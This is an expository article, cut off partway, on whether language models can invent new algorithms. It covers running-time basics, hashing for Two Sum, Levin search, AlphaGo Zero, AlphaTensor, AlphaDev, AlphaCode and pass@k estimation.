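# Can language models design new algorithms when no solution procedure is given?

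## What it means to design an algorithm

Algorithm design is the branch of computer science concerned with finding procedures that solve a stated problem correctly and without too much computation. For most of the field's history, people did all of this work. Since about 2023, researchers have also used large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually with a program that tests what the model proposes. Some of the resulting algorithms beat the best published ones. Researchers still disagree about how often the models find new ideas rather than retrieve and adapt old ones.

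### Problems, algorithms and running time

*Lecture 1*, from an algorithms course at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, defines a computational problem as a specification of the desired relationship between inputs and outputs. A particular input is an instance of the problem. An algorithm is a definite procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and it is correct if it halts with a correct output on every instance.

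In the programming problem Two Sum, the input is a list of whole numbers and a target, and the output is the positions of two entries that add up to the target. *Two sum (three solutions)* (Snowden, 2024) splits the specification into preconditions for the input and postconditions for the output. The preconditions require that exactly one pair in the list has the right sum, and the postconditions require two different positions whose numbers add up to the target. For the list 4, 11, 7, 2 and the target 9, the answer is the third and fourth positions.

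Someone who picks the 7 and the 2 from that list has solved one instance of the problem but has not designed an algorithm. In their survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish models that answer optimisation problems one at a time from models that write a reusable program, which then runs without further calls to the model.

The obvious algorithm for Two Sum tries every pair:

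```python
def pair_slow(numbers, target):
    for i in range(len(numbers)):
        for j in range(i + 1, len(numbers)):
            if numbers[i] + numbers[j] == target:
                return i, j
```

The double loop is correct because it checks every pair. Seconds are a poor measure of an algorithm's running time because they depend on the machine, so *Lecture 1* of Demaine, Ku and Solomon's introductory course at MIT counts elementary operations, such as adding two numbers or reading one cell of memory, and describes how the count grows with the input size n. Asymptotic running time is this growth without constant factors and smaller terms. A list of n numbers has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the double loop is quadratic, or O(n²). Doubling the length of the list roughly quadruples the work, whereas the work of a linear, or O(n), method only roughly doubles.

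An algorithm is conventionally considered efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. Exponential running times grow much faster. For the table, we assume, as Demaine and colleagues do, a machine that performs one operation per nanosecond.

| n | n² steps | Time | 2ⁿ steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | 0.4 microseconds | about 1 million | 1 millisecond |
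| 50 | 2,500 | 2.5 microseconds | about 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10 microseconds | about 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 1 millisecond | about 10³⁰¹ | 10²⁸¹ millennia |

Leaving out constant factors makes algorithms easy to compare, but it can mislead. A new algorithm with a better growth rate may have such a large constant factor that it is slower than the old one on any list of ordinary length. The input size above which the new algorithm is faster is called the crossover point.

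### The idea that makes the search linear

When the double loop reaches the 7 in the list above, the only possible partner is 2, but the loop still searches every remaining entry for it. If the program could check in a single step whether the number it needs had already appeared, and where, one pass through the list would be enough.

A hash table makes that possible. *Lecture 4* of the same course, by Demaine, Ku and Solomon, starts with a simpler device, an array with one slot for every number that could occur, so that the number serves as the address. Lookup takes one step, but an array for ten-letter names would fill about 17.6 terabytes, even at one bit per name. A hash table needs only roughly as many slots as there are entries. It uses a hash function, a short piece of arithmetic, to turn each number into a slot address. If two numbers land on the same slot, the table keeps both there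 in a chain. When the program picks its hash function at random from a suitable family, the expected length of a chain is at most 1 + (n − 1)/m for n entries and m slots, which stays small as long as m grows at least in proportion to n.

```python
def pair_fast(numbers, target):
    seen = {}                        # hash table: number -> position
    for j, x in enumerate(numbers):
        if target - x in seen:
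            return seen[target - x], j
        seen[x] = j
```

Proving this version correct takes a short argument. After the loop has processed the first k entries, either it has returned the pair, or the table holds all k entries and they do not include both members of the pair. So when the loop reaches the second member, the first is already in the table.

Snowden timed Python versions of both methods on lists with the matching pair at the end. At 1,600 numbers, the double loop took about 124,772 microseconds and the hash table took 94. Going from 800 numbers to 1,600 quadrupled the double loop's time and doubled the hash table's, as the theory predicts. (His double loop tries each pair in both orders, which doubles the work but doesn't change the growth rate.) He describes the hash table's linear time as a worst case, which is too strong. If the hash function sends every number to the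 same slot, each lookup is as slow as the inner loop it replaced. His timings could not have shown this, because his test lists held only zeros before the final pair, so the table never stored more than two keys.

The specification of Two Sum doesn't mention a table or stored history, or hint that one should look for a number's partner rather than for a pair. It also doesn't single out hashing as the right idea. Snowden's third method instead sorts the list and moves two markers inwards from the ends. Its running time is proportional to n log n, and it took 236 microseconds on the same test.

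Demaine and colleagues show that a program which can only compare numbers with one another needs at least about log n comparisons to find one among n. The bound does not apply to hashing, which computes an address from the number instead of relying only on comparisons. A designer who assumed that comparisons were the only permitted moves would never have invented hashing, and programming, unlike Go, has no rulebook that lists the permitted moves. There was also room for new designs within hashing. Quanta Magazine's *The Year in Computer Science* (2025) describes how Andrew Krapivin, then an undergraduate at Rutgers University, invented a new kind of hash table while working on another project and overturned a 40-year-old conjecture about how good such tables could be.

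### Problems with no known fast method

If the specification asks for a group of entries of any size that adds up to the target, instead of just two entries, the problem becomes subset sum. A list of n numbers has 2ⁿ groups, and nobody knows a method that solves the problem in time polynomial in the length of the input.

Subset sum is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. For subset sum, the program only has to add up the group. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, meaning that one can use it to solve all of them (MIT OpenCourseWare, *Recitation 19*, 2020). A fast method for one NP-hard problem would therefore yield fast methods for all of NP. Most researchers suspect that no such method exists. This conjecture is written P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems that some algorithm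 solves in polynomial time. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reported in late November that Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, but P ≠ NP itself was still a conjecture.

The list of NP-hard problems in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Introduction to Algorithms* (2020) includes Sudoku and the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Whether such problems have fast exact algorithms depends on P versus NP, which is unsolved, so delivery companies use heuristics, methods that usually give good answers but don't guarantee the best one. The simplest heuristic for the travelling salesman problem is nearest neighbour, which goes from each city to the closest one not yet visited. It is quick and often finds a tolerable route, but it finds a poor one on some maps.

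### How a language model writes a program

A language model writes a program the same way it writes any other text. It uses the prompt and everything written so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The software around it draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again. Early tokens strongly affect the rest of the program. A line that creates an empty table makes the single-pass method a likely continuation, while the opening of a second loop makes the quadratic method likely. A model that answers at once has in effect settled on a method within a line or two. A reasoning model is trained further by reinforcement learning to write out long working before it answers. In that training, the model attempts problems with checkable answers, and the training procedure raises the probability of working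 that ended in a correct one. The model can use this working to propose the double loop, count its steps, find that it is too slow, and try something else before it begins the final program.

### Four tasks, from closed to open

How much of the idea a designer has to supply depends on the task.

| Task | Example | What the designer has to do without |
|---|---|---|
| Applying a named method | "Find the two numbers, using a hash table." | Nothing but the code |
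| Exact problem | "Find the two numbers in a list of a million within a second." | The idea, which the problem setter knows |
| Score-based problem | "Write a program that finds short round trips through any 1,000 cities." | The idea, and the best possible score |
| Open research problem | "Decide 3-SAT in less than exponential time." | The idea, and any assurance that one exists |

The time limit in the exact problem rules out the slow method, as the words "using a hash table" did in the line above it. On a million numbers, the double loop may need 500 billion additions, which would take over eight minutes at one per nanosecond, so a program that uses it is correct but too slow to pass. Score-based problems are more forgiving because nearest neighbour already earns a score, so the designer can improve on a first attempt. A problem's openness therefore doesn't determine its difficulty, and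 a designer who would make steady progress on a score-based problem may fail to solve a hard exact one.

Each task also needs an evaluator, a program, test set or proof checker used to judge whether a candidate algorithm is correct and how good it is. Tests work well for exact problems and score-based ones. They cannot settle most open research problems, because establishing a running time for all inputs takes a proof rather than a finite set of tests.

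3-SAT was an open research problem of this sort until October 2026. The problem is to decide whether some setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, notes that a method from 1985 reduces this to about 1.618ⁿ, which is still exponential. The exponential time hypothesis held that every method would take exponential time. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published proofs that the hypothesis is false. Shiva Kintali's simplified version of OpenAI's proof gives, for any ε above zero, however small, an algorithm whose running time grows no faster than 2^(εn) times a polynomial.

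The algorithm is impractical. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's parameters that it is a plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, so it could only become faster than exhaustive search on inputs too large for any computer to store. This does not weaken the result as an answer to the research question, which was only about how running time grows.

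### The question, and how one could answer it

Can a language model find an idea like the hash table when that idea is in neither the prompt nor a textbook, and how would anyone know?

Leaving the idea out of the prompt is easy, but keeping it from the model is much harder. The training data of any current model contains the hash-table solution to Two Sum many times over, so a correct answer could be pure recall. Speed is also weak evidence that a model has designed an algorithm. *AlgoTune* (Press, Amos and colleagues, 2025) asked models for code that would run faster than standard software on 120 computational tasks. Its agent's programs were 1.58 times faster on average, but through surface-level optimisation, and the researchers found no algorithmic innovation. Newer models have long since overtaken those of 2025, but faster code still doesn't imply a new algorithm. Removing the repeated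 pairs from Snowden's double loop, for example, would make it faster without any new idea about the problem.

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tried to remove models' knowledge of known algorithms and then test whether the models could reinvent them. They chose 20 classic algorithms and three small open-weight models, of 4 to 12 billion parameters, and trained the models to stop disclosing one algorithm at a time. Each altered model then got programming problems with a time limit tailored to the missing algorithm, a Python interpreter, feedback on failed attempts, and 128 trials. For 9 of the 20 algorithms, no model recovered the algorithm in any trial without hints. Long reasoning helped. A Qwen model that used it succeeded in 30.1% of trials, compared with 6.6% for a Qwen model of the same size that did not.

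The results with hints are the experiment's clearest evidence that a model can fail to devise an algorithm it is able to implement. One of the missing algorithms reverses the Burrows–Wheeler transform, which rearranges text to make it easier to compress. The Qwen reasoning model failed in all 128 trials without a hint, failed again with a general hint, and succeeded every time when the prompt explained the steps.

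It is less clear how much this shows about language models in general. Zhao and colleagues treat their recovery rates as an approximate upper bound on the models' ability to invent, since some knowledge of the algorithm may survive the training. But the training also damaged the models. The largest of the three, Gemma-4-12B, fell from 82.2% to 45.6% on a mathematics test after being trained to forget the Burrows–Wheeler algorithm, so some of its failures may reflect a weaker model rather than a missing idea. The task descriptions labeled "no hint" also gave some help. One asked outright for a shortest-path algorithm with quadratic running time, and it is useful to know that such an algorithm exists. The three models are also tiny by the standards of late 2026.

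Researchers can test a model on an open problem without first making it forget anything, because no textbook contains the answer. Textbooks may still contain the techniques that the answer uses, however. For example, Kintali's version of the 3-SAT proof begins with sparsification, which complexity theorists have used for decades to break a formula into simpler ones.

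## Fixed moves in Go, unlisted ideas in programming

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned the game without seeing any human play, so it could not have copied its strategies from people. A machine can therefore find strong ideas in Go through search and practice alone. Whether the same method can design algorithms depends on how much of its success came from the rules of the game.

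### What the rules of Go supply

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) lists everything built into AlphaGo Zero. The program has the set of legal moves in every position and rules that determine which position follows each move. A game ends when both players pass or after 722 moves, and a scoring rule then determines the winner. The program also has the shape of the board and the fact that the rules stay the same when the board is rotated or reflected. The program learns everything else by playing against itself, starting with random moves.

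AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) encodes the possible moves as a fixed list for each game, with 362 entries for Go, 4,672 for chess and 11,259 for shogi. In any position, the program sets the probability of illegal moves to zero and chooses among the rest. In 100-game matches, it lost no games to Stockfish, a champion chess program, and eight to Elmo, a champion shogi program. AlphaZero uses the same training procedure for all three games but trains a separate network for each, and a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026).

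### One round of tree search

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) estimate that Go has about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game, far too many for a program to try every sequence. AlphaGo Zero uses a neural network to choose which sequences to explore. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move and a value that predicts the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

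The search builds a tree of positions, with the current one at the root. For each move a from a position s, it stores the network's probability P(s, a), the number of visits so far N(s, a), and the average value Q(s, a) of the positions it has reached through that move. A round starts at the root and repeatedly follows the move with the highest total of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(total visits to all moves from s) / (1 + N(s, a))

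where c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Q favours moves that have worked out well. The other term is a bonus for moves that the network considers likely but the search has rarely visited. Suppose that c is 1 and a position has only two legal moves:

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 8 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

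The search follows B, although A has the higher average. When it reaches a position not yet in the tree, it adds that position and uses the network to compute the position's move probabilities and value. It then goes back up the path, adding one to each visit count and updating each average. If the new value is −0.4, B's average drops to −0.2 and its total to 0.12, so the search follows A in the next round.

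AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 of these rounds before each move and is then more likely to play the moves with the most visits. The visit counts are usually a better guide than the network's original probabilities, so they also serve as training data. After each game, the training procedure adjusts the network so that its probabilities move towards the visit counts and its values towards the actual result. The improved network strengthens the next search, which then produces better training data. After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

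Search still improved AlphaGo Zero's play after training. A larger version, trained for 40 days, reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search. Its network alone reached 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search. A player rated 200 Elo points higher wins about three games in four.

### Programs also come from a finite alphabet

It is tempting to say that programming is harder because Go has a finite list of moves and a programmer's options are endless. Taken literally, this is wrong. A language model also picks from a fixed list each time it adds a token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^500, or 10^2,500, possible texts of 500 tokens. Go has about 250^150, or roughly 10^360, sequences of moves. (Estimates for Go vary with what one counts. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*,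 use 10^700 games.)

The space of programs is much larger at that length, but nobody could search either space exhaustively. Shorter programs have a smaller space. The hash-table solution to Two Sum is only about 50 tokens long, and there are some 10^250 texts of that length, far fewer than the number of Go games. Size therefore cannot be the main obstacle.

Every entry on Go's list is a complete move with an exact result, but no single entry on the list of tokens expresses the idea of storing earlier numbers so that the program can match a later one with its partner. That idea takes several lines of code, and the list doesn't show that those lines belong together.

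### Why programs are harder to search

AlphaGo Zero can evaluate a half-finished game because it has trained on millions of games played to a result. A half-written program is much harder to evaluate. After the line that creates an empty table, a program could become the hash-table solution or never use the table at all. The value of a Go position also depends on later moves, but good and bad positions both lead to plenty of wins and losses, from which a network can learn the difference. In programming, almost every random continuation fails, whether or not the program started with the right idea, so the average result is a poor measure of the beginning.

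Small edits can also have large effects. If the hash-table program is changed to store each number just before looking for its partner, instead of just after, it still gives the right answer for the list 4, 11, 7, 2 and the target 9. But for the list 4, 1, 7 and the target 8, it pairs the 4 with itself. A single stone can decide a game of Go too, but the network can usually learn from similar positions, whereas two programs that differ by one line may compute entirely different things.

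Rewards are also rarer in programming than in Go. When two beginners play Go, one of them wins, so even AlphaGo Zero's first random games contained information about which moves were better. Self-play also continually provided opponents of about the right strength. A random string of tokens will almost certainly not run, let alone solve the problem, and a search that produces only failures provides no information about how to improve. Problems that grade solutions by a score, rather than as pass or fail, largely avoid this difficulty.

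Go's limit of 722 moves has no natural counterpart in programming. A program can be any length, and even a short one can run forever. People who search for programs limit their length and running time, at the risk of excluding the answer.

Finally, Go has a scoring rule that works for every finished game, whereas no general procedure can tell whether a program is correct. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, not of its text. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

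No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it solves Two Sum. Suppose a checker could. Given any program P and input x, we could write a new program that runs P on x, ignores the result, and then solves Two Sum with a hash table. The new program solves Two Sum exactly when P stops on x, so the checker would also decide whether P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs and inputs.

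Rice's theorem still allows us to prove that a particular program is correct, as in the short argument about the hash table. It also allows a complete checker for a restricted class of programs. Searching only within such a class turned out to be a practical way to make algorithm design more like Go.

### Levin's universal search

In principle, a fixed procedure can find fast algorithms for a large class of problems. In 1973, Leonid Levin described a universal search for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as Two Sum, where checking takes one addition. The procedure runs every possible program but gives shorter ones more time.

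It works in phases. In phase k, it runs every program of at most k bits, giving a program of length L a total of 2^(k − L) steps, and checks its output. It encodes programs so that none is the beginning of another, so phase k takes at most 2^k steps in total. If some program of length L can find an answer and have it checked in t steps, the search succeeds no later than the first phase in which that program gets t steps. All the phases through that one take fewer than 4 · 2^L · t steps together.

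The program's length L does not depend on the input, so 4 · 2^L is a constant factor. Levin's search therefore has the same asymptotic running time as the best program for the problem, even if nobody knows that program. If P = NP, for example, Levin's search already solves subset sum in polynomial time whenever a solution exists.

The constant makes the method useless in practice. At about 17 bits per token, the hash-table program is about 830 bits long, so the constant is about 2^830, or 10^250. A more compact programming language would not shrink it enough. Even a 100-bit program, about a dozen typed characters long, gives a factor of more than 10^30, which means trillions of years of computation.

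So a machine can carry out every step of algorithm design, at least for problems with checkable answers, but it needs a better way to decide which programs to try. Levin's search treats all programs of the same length alike. If a language model instead gave the right program a probability of one in a thousand, sampling from the model would find it after about a thousand attempts on average.

### AlphaTensor and the multiplication of matrices

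In 2022, DeepMind tried with AlphaTensor to make the design of matrix multiplication algorithms enough like a board game for AlphaZero's method to work. Matrix multiplication takes up much of the computation in neural networks and scientific software. AlphaTensor is not a language model, and it learned only from the game and from artificial examples.

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. If a 2 by 2 matrix A has the rows a1, a2 and a3, a4, and B has the rows b1, b2 and b3, b4, then the four entries of their product are

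```text
c1 = a1·b1 + a2·b3        c2 = a1·b2 + a2·b4
c3 = a3·b1 + a4·b3        c4 = a3·b2 + a4·b4
```

The school method computes these with eight multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed that seven are enough:

```text
m1 = (a1 + a4)·(b1 + b4)      m5 = (a1 + a2)·b4
m2 = (a3 + a4)·b1             m6 = (a3 − a1)·(b1 + b2)
m3 = a1·(b2 − b4)             m7 = (a2 − a4)·(b3 + b4)
m4 = a4·(b3 − b1)

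c1 = m1 + m4 − m5 + m7        c2 = m3 + m5
c3 = m2 + m4                  c4 = m1 − m2 + m3 + m6
```

For single numbers, the extra additions outweigh the saving. But the entries can be large blocks of a bigger matrix, and multiplying two blocks takes much longer than adding them. Applying the trick again inside each block reduces the growth in running time from n³ to about n^2.81. Later researchers have lowered the exponent further.

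Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for faster methods into a single-player game. For multiplying two 2 by 2 matrices, A and B, the board is a 4 by 4 by 4 block of numbers, called a tensor. It has one cell for every combination of an entry of A, an entry of B and an entry of their product, AB. A cell starts at 1 if its entry of A times its entry of B is one of the terms summed to give its entry of AB, and at 0 otherwise. Eight of the 64 cells therefore start at 1.

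Each move stands for one multiplication and consists of three vectors, u, v and w, with four entries each. The vector u sets which entries of A to add or subtract before multiplying, v does the same for B, and w sets which entries of the product receive the result. The game then subtracts u_i · v_j · w_k from each cell (i, j, k), and the player wins when every cell is zero. The moves then add up to the original tensor, which guarantees that the algorithm works for every pair of matrices. The game needs no test inputs, and Rice's theorem is no obstacle, because every finished game describes a simple formula that a computer can check completely.

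If each entry must be −1, 0 or 1, there are 3^12, or 531,441, possible triples. The school method takes eight moves, each of which turns one cell from 1 to 0. Strassen's method takes seven, and his m1 corresponds to the triple in which all three vectors are (1, 0, 0, 1). This move clears two of the ones but puts −1 in six cells that held 0, so the number of non-zero cells rises from 8 to 12. Each of Strassen's seven moves raises that number if it comes first. There are only about 10^40 sequences of seven moves, far fewer than there are possible games of Go, but a player who judged moves by the number of non-zero cells left would always prefer the school method.

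AlphaTensor learned to estimate how many moves a position still needed. It lost one point for each move, and if a game reached the move limit, it lost more points depending on how complicated the remaining block was, so even the scores of failed games were informative. Building a tensor from a few simple pieces is easy but breaking one into them is hard, so Fawzi and colleagues also generated five million random tensors with known solutions for the network to imitate. For 4 by 4 matrices, the same three values allow about 8 × 10^22 triples, too many to list, so the network proposed a sample of moves for the tree search to consider.

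AlphaTensor rediscovered Strassen's method and improved on the best known results for several matrix sizes. It multiplied a 4 by 5 matrix by a 5 by 5 matrix with 76 multiplications, down from the previous best of 80. For 4 by 4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, it found a method with 47 multiplications, whereas applying Strassen's method twice takes 49. With ordinary numbers, it found more than 14,000 essentially different methods with 49 multiplications, but none with fewer.

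Fawzi and colleagues point out that the player can only use coefficients from a list people choose in advance, such as the whole numbers from −2 to 2, and that a better algorithm may need others. In May 2025, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues) reported a method for multiplying complex-valued 4 by 4 matrices with 48 multiplications. A language-model system found the method by rewriting programs.

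Each game is also limited to matrices of one fixed size. One can apply the result to blocks of larger matrices, but the game doesn't produce a rule for all sizes. In one experiment, AlphaTensor searched for ways to multiply a vector by an n × n skew-symmetric matrix, whose entries change sign when one reflects it across the diagonal. It found solutions for n from 3 to 6. The researchers then noticed a pattern in these solutions, extended it to every n, and proved that it worked. The resulting algorithm uses about n²/2 multiplications instead of n².

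### AlphaDev and short sorting programs

In 2023, AlphaDev applied the same approach to a problem closer to ordinary programming. It built programs to sort very short lists, a step that larger sorting programs repeat many times. Its moves were processor instructions, such as copying a number, comparing two numbers, or copying a number only if the last comparison had a certain result.

Mankowitz and colleagues chose a setting in which unfinished programs could run, which made them easier to judge. After each new instruction, the game ran the program so far on a set of test lists and compared the output with the correctly sorted lists. AlphaDev also received the contents of the processor's memory after each run. The reward combined correctness with speed, which the researchers judged by either the number of instructions or the measured running time. Small changes were still a difficulty, since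 one wrong instruction could ruin the whole program.

| Task | AlphaDev's instructions | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Sort exactly 3 numbers | 17 | 18 |
| Sort exactly 4 numbers | 28 | 28 |
| Sort exactly 5 numbers | 42 | 46 |
| Sort up to 5 numbers | 63 | 115 |

In one case, AlphaDev saved an instruction in the standard program for sorting three numbers. That program computes the smallest of A, B and C, but an earlier step has already ensured that B is no larger than C, so the smaller of A and B is enough. This improvement refines a known method and is not a new way to sort. For lists of varying length, however, AlphaDev found a different structure. Its program for up to four numbers sorts the first three and then inserts the fourth, while the benchmark uses a separate routine for each length.

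The LLVM project added AlphaDev's routines for sorting three, four and five numbers to its widely used C++ library. According to Mankowitz and colleagues, the routines made sorting up to 70% faster for five numbers and about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000.

Later work cast doubt on how much of this required learning. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023) presents an ordinary C++ routine for sorting three numbers that beat AlphaDev's in two online timings. After subtracting the overhead, AlphaDev's version took about 6% longer with one compiler and 24% longer with another, though two runs are weak evidence about speed. Newer versions of both compilers turned the faster routine into 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's, so the shortest program is evidently not always the fastest.

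Ullrich and Hack (2025), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, established the minimum length of a program for sorting four numbers in this setting. They used A* search, a classical method that extends the partial solution with the lowest estimated total cost. On an ordinary laptop, they generated sorting programs about 100 times faster than AlphaDev had on a cluster of specialised chips.

Mankowitz and colleagues compared AlphaDev with a search that made random changes to programs. The random search did worse when it started from nothing, but when it started from a nearly optimal program, it matched AlphaDev on lists of fixed length and used less computation. AlphaDev kept its advantage on lists of varying length, where programs have to branch and length is a poor guide to speed. For the simplest sorting tasks, the decisive step may therefore have been defining a game small enough for several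 kinds of search to find good programs.

### What people fixed before play began

In Go, the rules existed long before the program. For AlphaTensor and AlphaDev, the researchers had to write them.

| | Go | AlphaTensor | AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move | Place a stone or pass | Choose three vectors | Add an instruction |
| Next position | Follows from the rules | Subtract the move from the tensor | Run the program on test lists |
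| End | Two passes, or 722 moves | All zeros, or the move limit | A limit on steps |
| Reward | Win or loss | Fewer moves | Correctness and speed |

The most important choice for AlphaTensor was to describe matrix multiplication algorithms as ways of breaking up a tensor. Mathematicians had found that description decades earlier, so AlphaTensor did not have to rediscover it. People also chose the matrix sizes, the permitted coefficients, the type of arithmetic and the move limit. According to Google DeepMind's announcement (2022), the team also had to develop a neural network suited to the problem, a procedure for generating artificial examples and a way to exploit the problem's symmetries.

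For AlphaDev, people chose the kind of list to sort, the available instructions and the tests. They also removed moves that seemed unnecessary. For instance, a program could read and write each memory location only once and could not make two comparisons in a row. Such rules speed up the search by excluding many pointless programs, but they also exclude every algorithm that needs to read or write the same location twice.

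Neither game could have led to the hash table. AlphaTensor can only multiply combinations of entries from two matrices and add up the results, while a hash table has to return to the same memory locations repeatedly. The researchers could have added moves, but they would have needed some idea of which moves an undiscovered algorithm would use. An ordinary programming language such as Python can express hashing and any other algorithm, but using one makes rewards rare again, and no general checker can judge the programs.

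## Generating programs by sampling, filtering and trained reasoning

The simplest way to search without a list of moves is to have a language model write many complete programs, run them, and keep the ones that work. Unlike Levin's universal search, this method concentrates on programs that resemble the human-written code in the model's training data.

### AlphaCode and AlphaCode 2

In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode became the first system to compete with people in programming contests. Contest problems are exact problems, because a program has to pass every test within a time limit. Contestants see a few example tests, but the judges also run hidden ones. Mike Mirzayanov, the founder of the contest website Codeforces, said in a comment published by Google DeepMind (2022) that he had been sceptical because even simple problems often require contestants to invent an algorithm as well as implement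 it, and he considered inventing it the most difficult part.

DeepMind trained AlphaCode's language models on public code from GitHub and then on about 13,000 contest problems with human solutions. For each new problem, AlphaCode wrote up to a million candidate programs but could submit only ten.

To choose them, it first ran every candidate on the example tests and discarded those that failed. This removed about 99% of the candidates but often left thousands. Passing an example is weak evidence that a program is correct. If the only example for Two Sum were the list 4, 11, 7, 2 with the target 9, a program that always returned the third and fourth positions would pass.

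A separate model then generated new test inputs. The correct outputs were unknown, but AlphaCode could still run the remaining programs on these inputs and cluster those with identical outputs. It submitted one program from each cluster, starting with the largest. A large cluster was more likely to be correct because correct programs tend to behave alike, while incorrect ones can fail in many different ways. Clustering also kept AlphaCode from using all ten submissions on versions of the same mistake.

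In simulated runs of ten Codeforces contests from December 2021, AlphaCode ranked on average in the top 54.3% of participants. On a separate set of problems, each tenfold increase in candidate programs per problem raised the share it solved by a few percentage points, from 21.0% with 1,000 candidates to 26.2% with 10,000, 31.8% with 100,000 and 34.2% with a million.

AlphaCode 2 kept this design but used a stronger language model, Gemini Pro, and added a scoring model to pick the most promising program from each of the ten largest clusters. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023), it solved 43% of 77 contest problems, compared with 25% for AlphaCode. It did better than an estimated 85% of contestants, compared with an estimated 46% for AlphaCode. AlphaCode 2 needed about 100 candidates per problem to match what AlphaCode achieved with a million, so the better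 model reduced the sampling needed by a factor of about 10,000.

### Measuring success with pass@k

Researchers usually measure this kind of sampling with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs is correct. The standard way to estimate it comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex. One samples n programs, where n is at least k, counts the c correct ones, and computes

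pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct program. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

Suppose that 4 of 200 sampled programs are correct and k is 10. Most factors in the fraction cancel, which leaves

```text
C(196, 10) / C(200, 10) = (190 · 189 · 188 · 187) / (200 · 199 · 198 · 197) ≈ 0.813
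```

so pass@10 is about 18.7%. It is tempting to take the success rate of 4/200, or 2%, and compute 1 − 0.98¹⁰ instead, which gives 18.3%. But the 2% is itself an estimate. When it is too low by chance, the result falls by more than it rises when the estimate is too high by the same amount, so this formula gives answers that are too low on average. Chen and colleagues' formula has no such bias. It does assume that the samples are independent, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out, so it does not fit a system that revises each program in light of the previous one.

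Codex solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. This measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if any of the k sampled programs is correct, which assumes a perfect way to recognise a correct program. A further trained version of Codex produced a correct program within 100 samples for 77.5% of the problems. When Chen and colleagues picked one of the 100 without running the tests, choosing the program to whose tokens the model assigned the highest probability on average, it was correct for only 44.5% of the problems.

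### Ideas with almost no probability

Suppose a model arrives at the right idea with probability q and then codes it correctly with probability r. Each sample succeeds with probability q · r, so the first success takes 1/(q · r) samples on average. If q is one in a billion and r is one half, the average is two billion samples, and perfect coding would still require one billion.

| Chance that one sample succeeds | Chance within 100 samples | Chance within a million |
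|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 39% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 63% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00001% | 0.1% |

This also helps explain why AlphaCode improves slowly with more samples. The chance that a sample succeeds varies enormously between problems, so taking ten times as many samples mainly adds problems that were almost solvable with the smaller number.

One way to find rarer ideas is to make the samples more varied. AlphaCode's prompts included tags chosen at random from the 50 most popular on Codeforces, such as "greedy" or "dp" (dynamic programming). Each tag prompted the model to try a known technique, so tags could not suggest one that nobody had invented. In a test with a smaller model, adding random tags and difficulty ratings raised the share of problems solved from 18.7% to 19.3%, which is within the experiment's margin of error.

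It is hard to tell from samples whether an idea is rare or absent. A model with a 2% chance of success per trial would fail all 128 trials in Zhao and colleagues' forgetting experiment about 8% of the time.

### Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers

Sampling more programs leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, whereas the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models changes them.

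In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) trained a small Nvidia model on 2,847 contest problems. In each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 64 problems. Each answer contained the model's working, which could be up to 255,000 tokens long, and a final program. The training software compiled and ran each program and gave the answer a reward of 1 if the program earned full credit and 0 otherwise.

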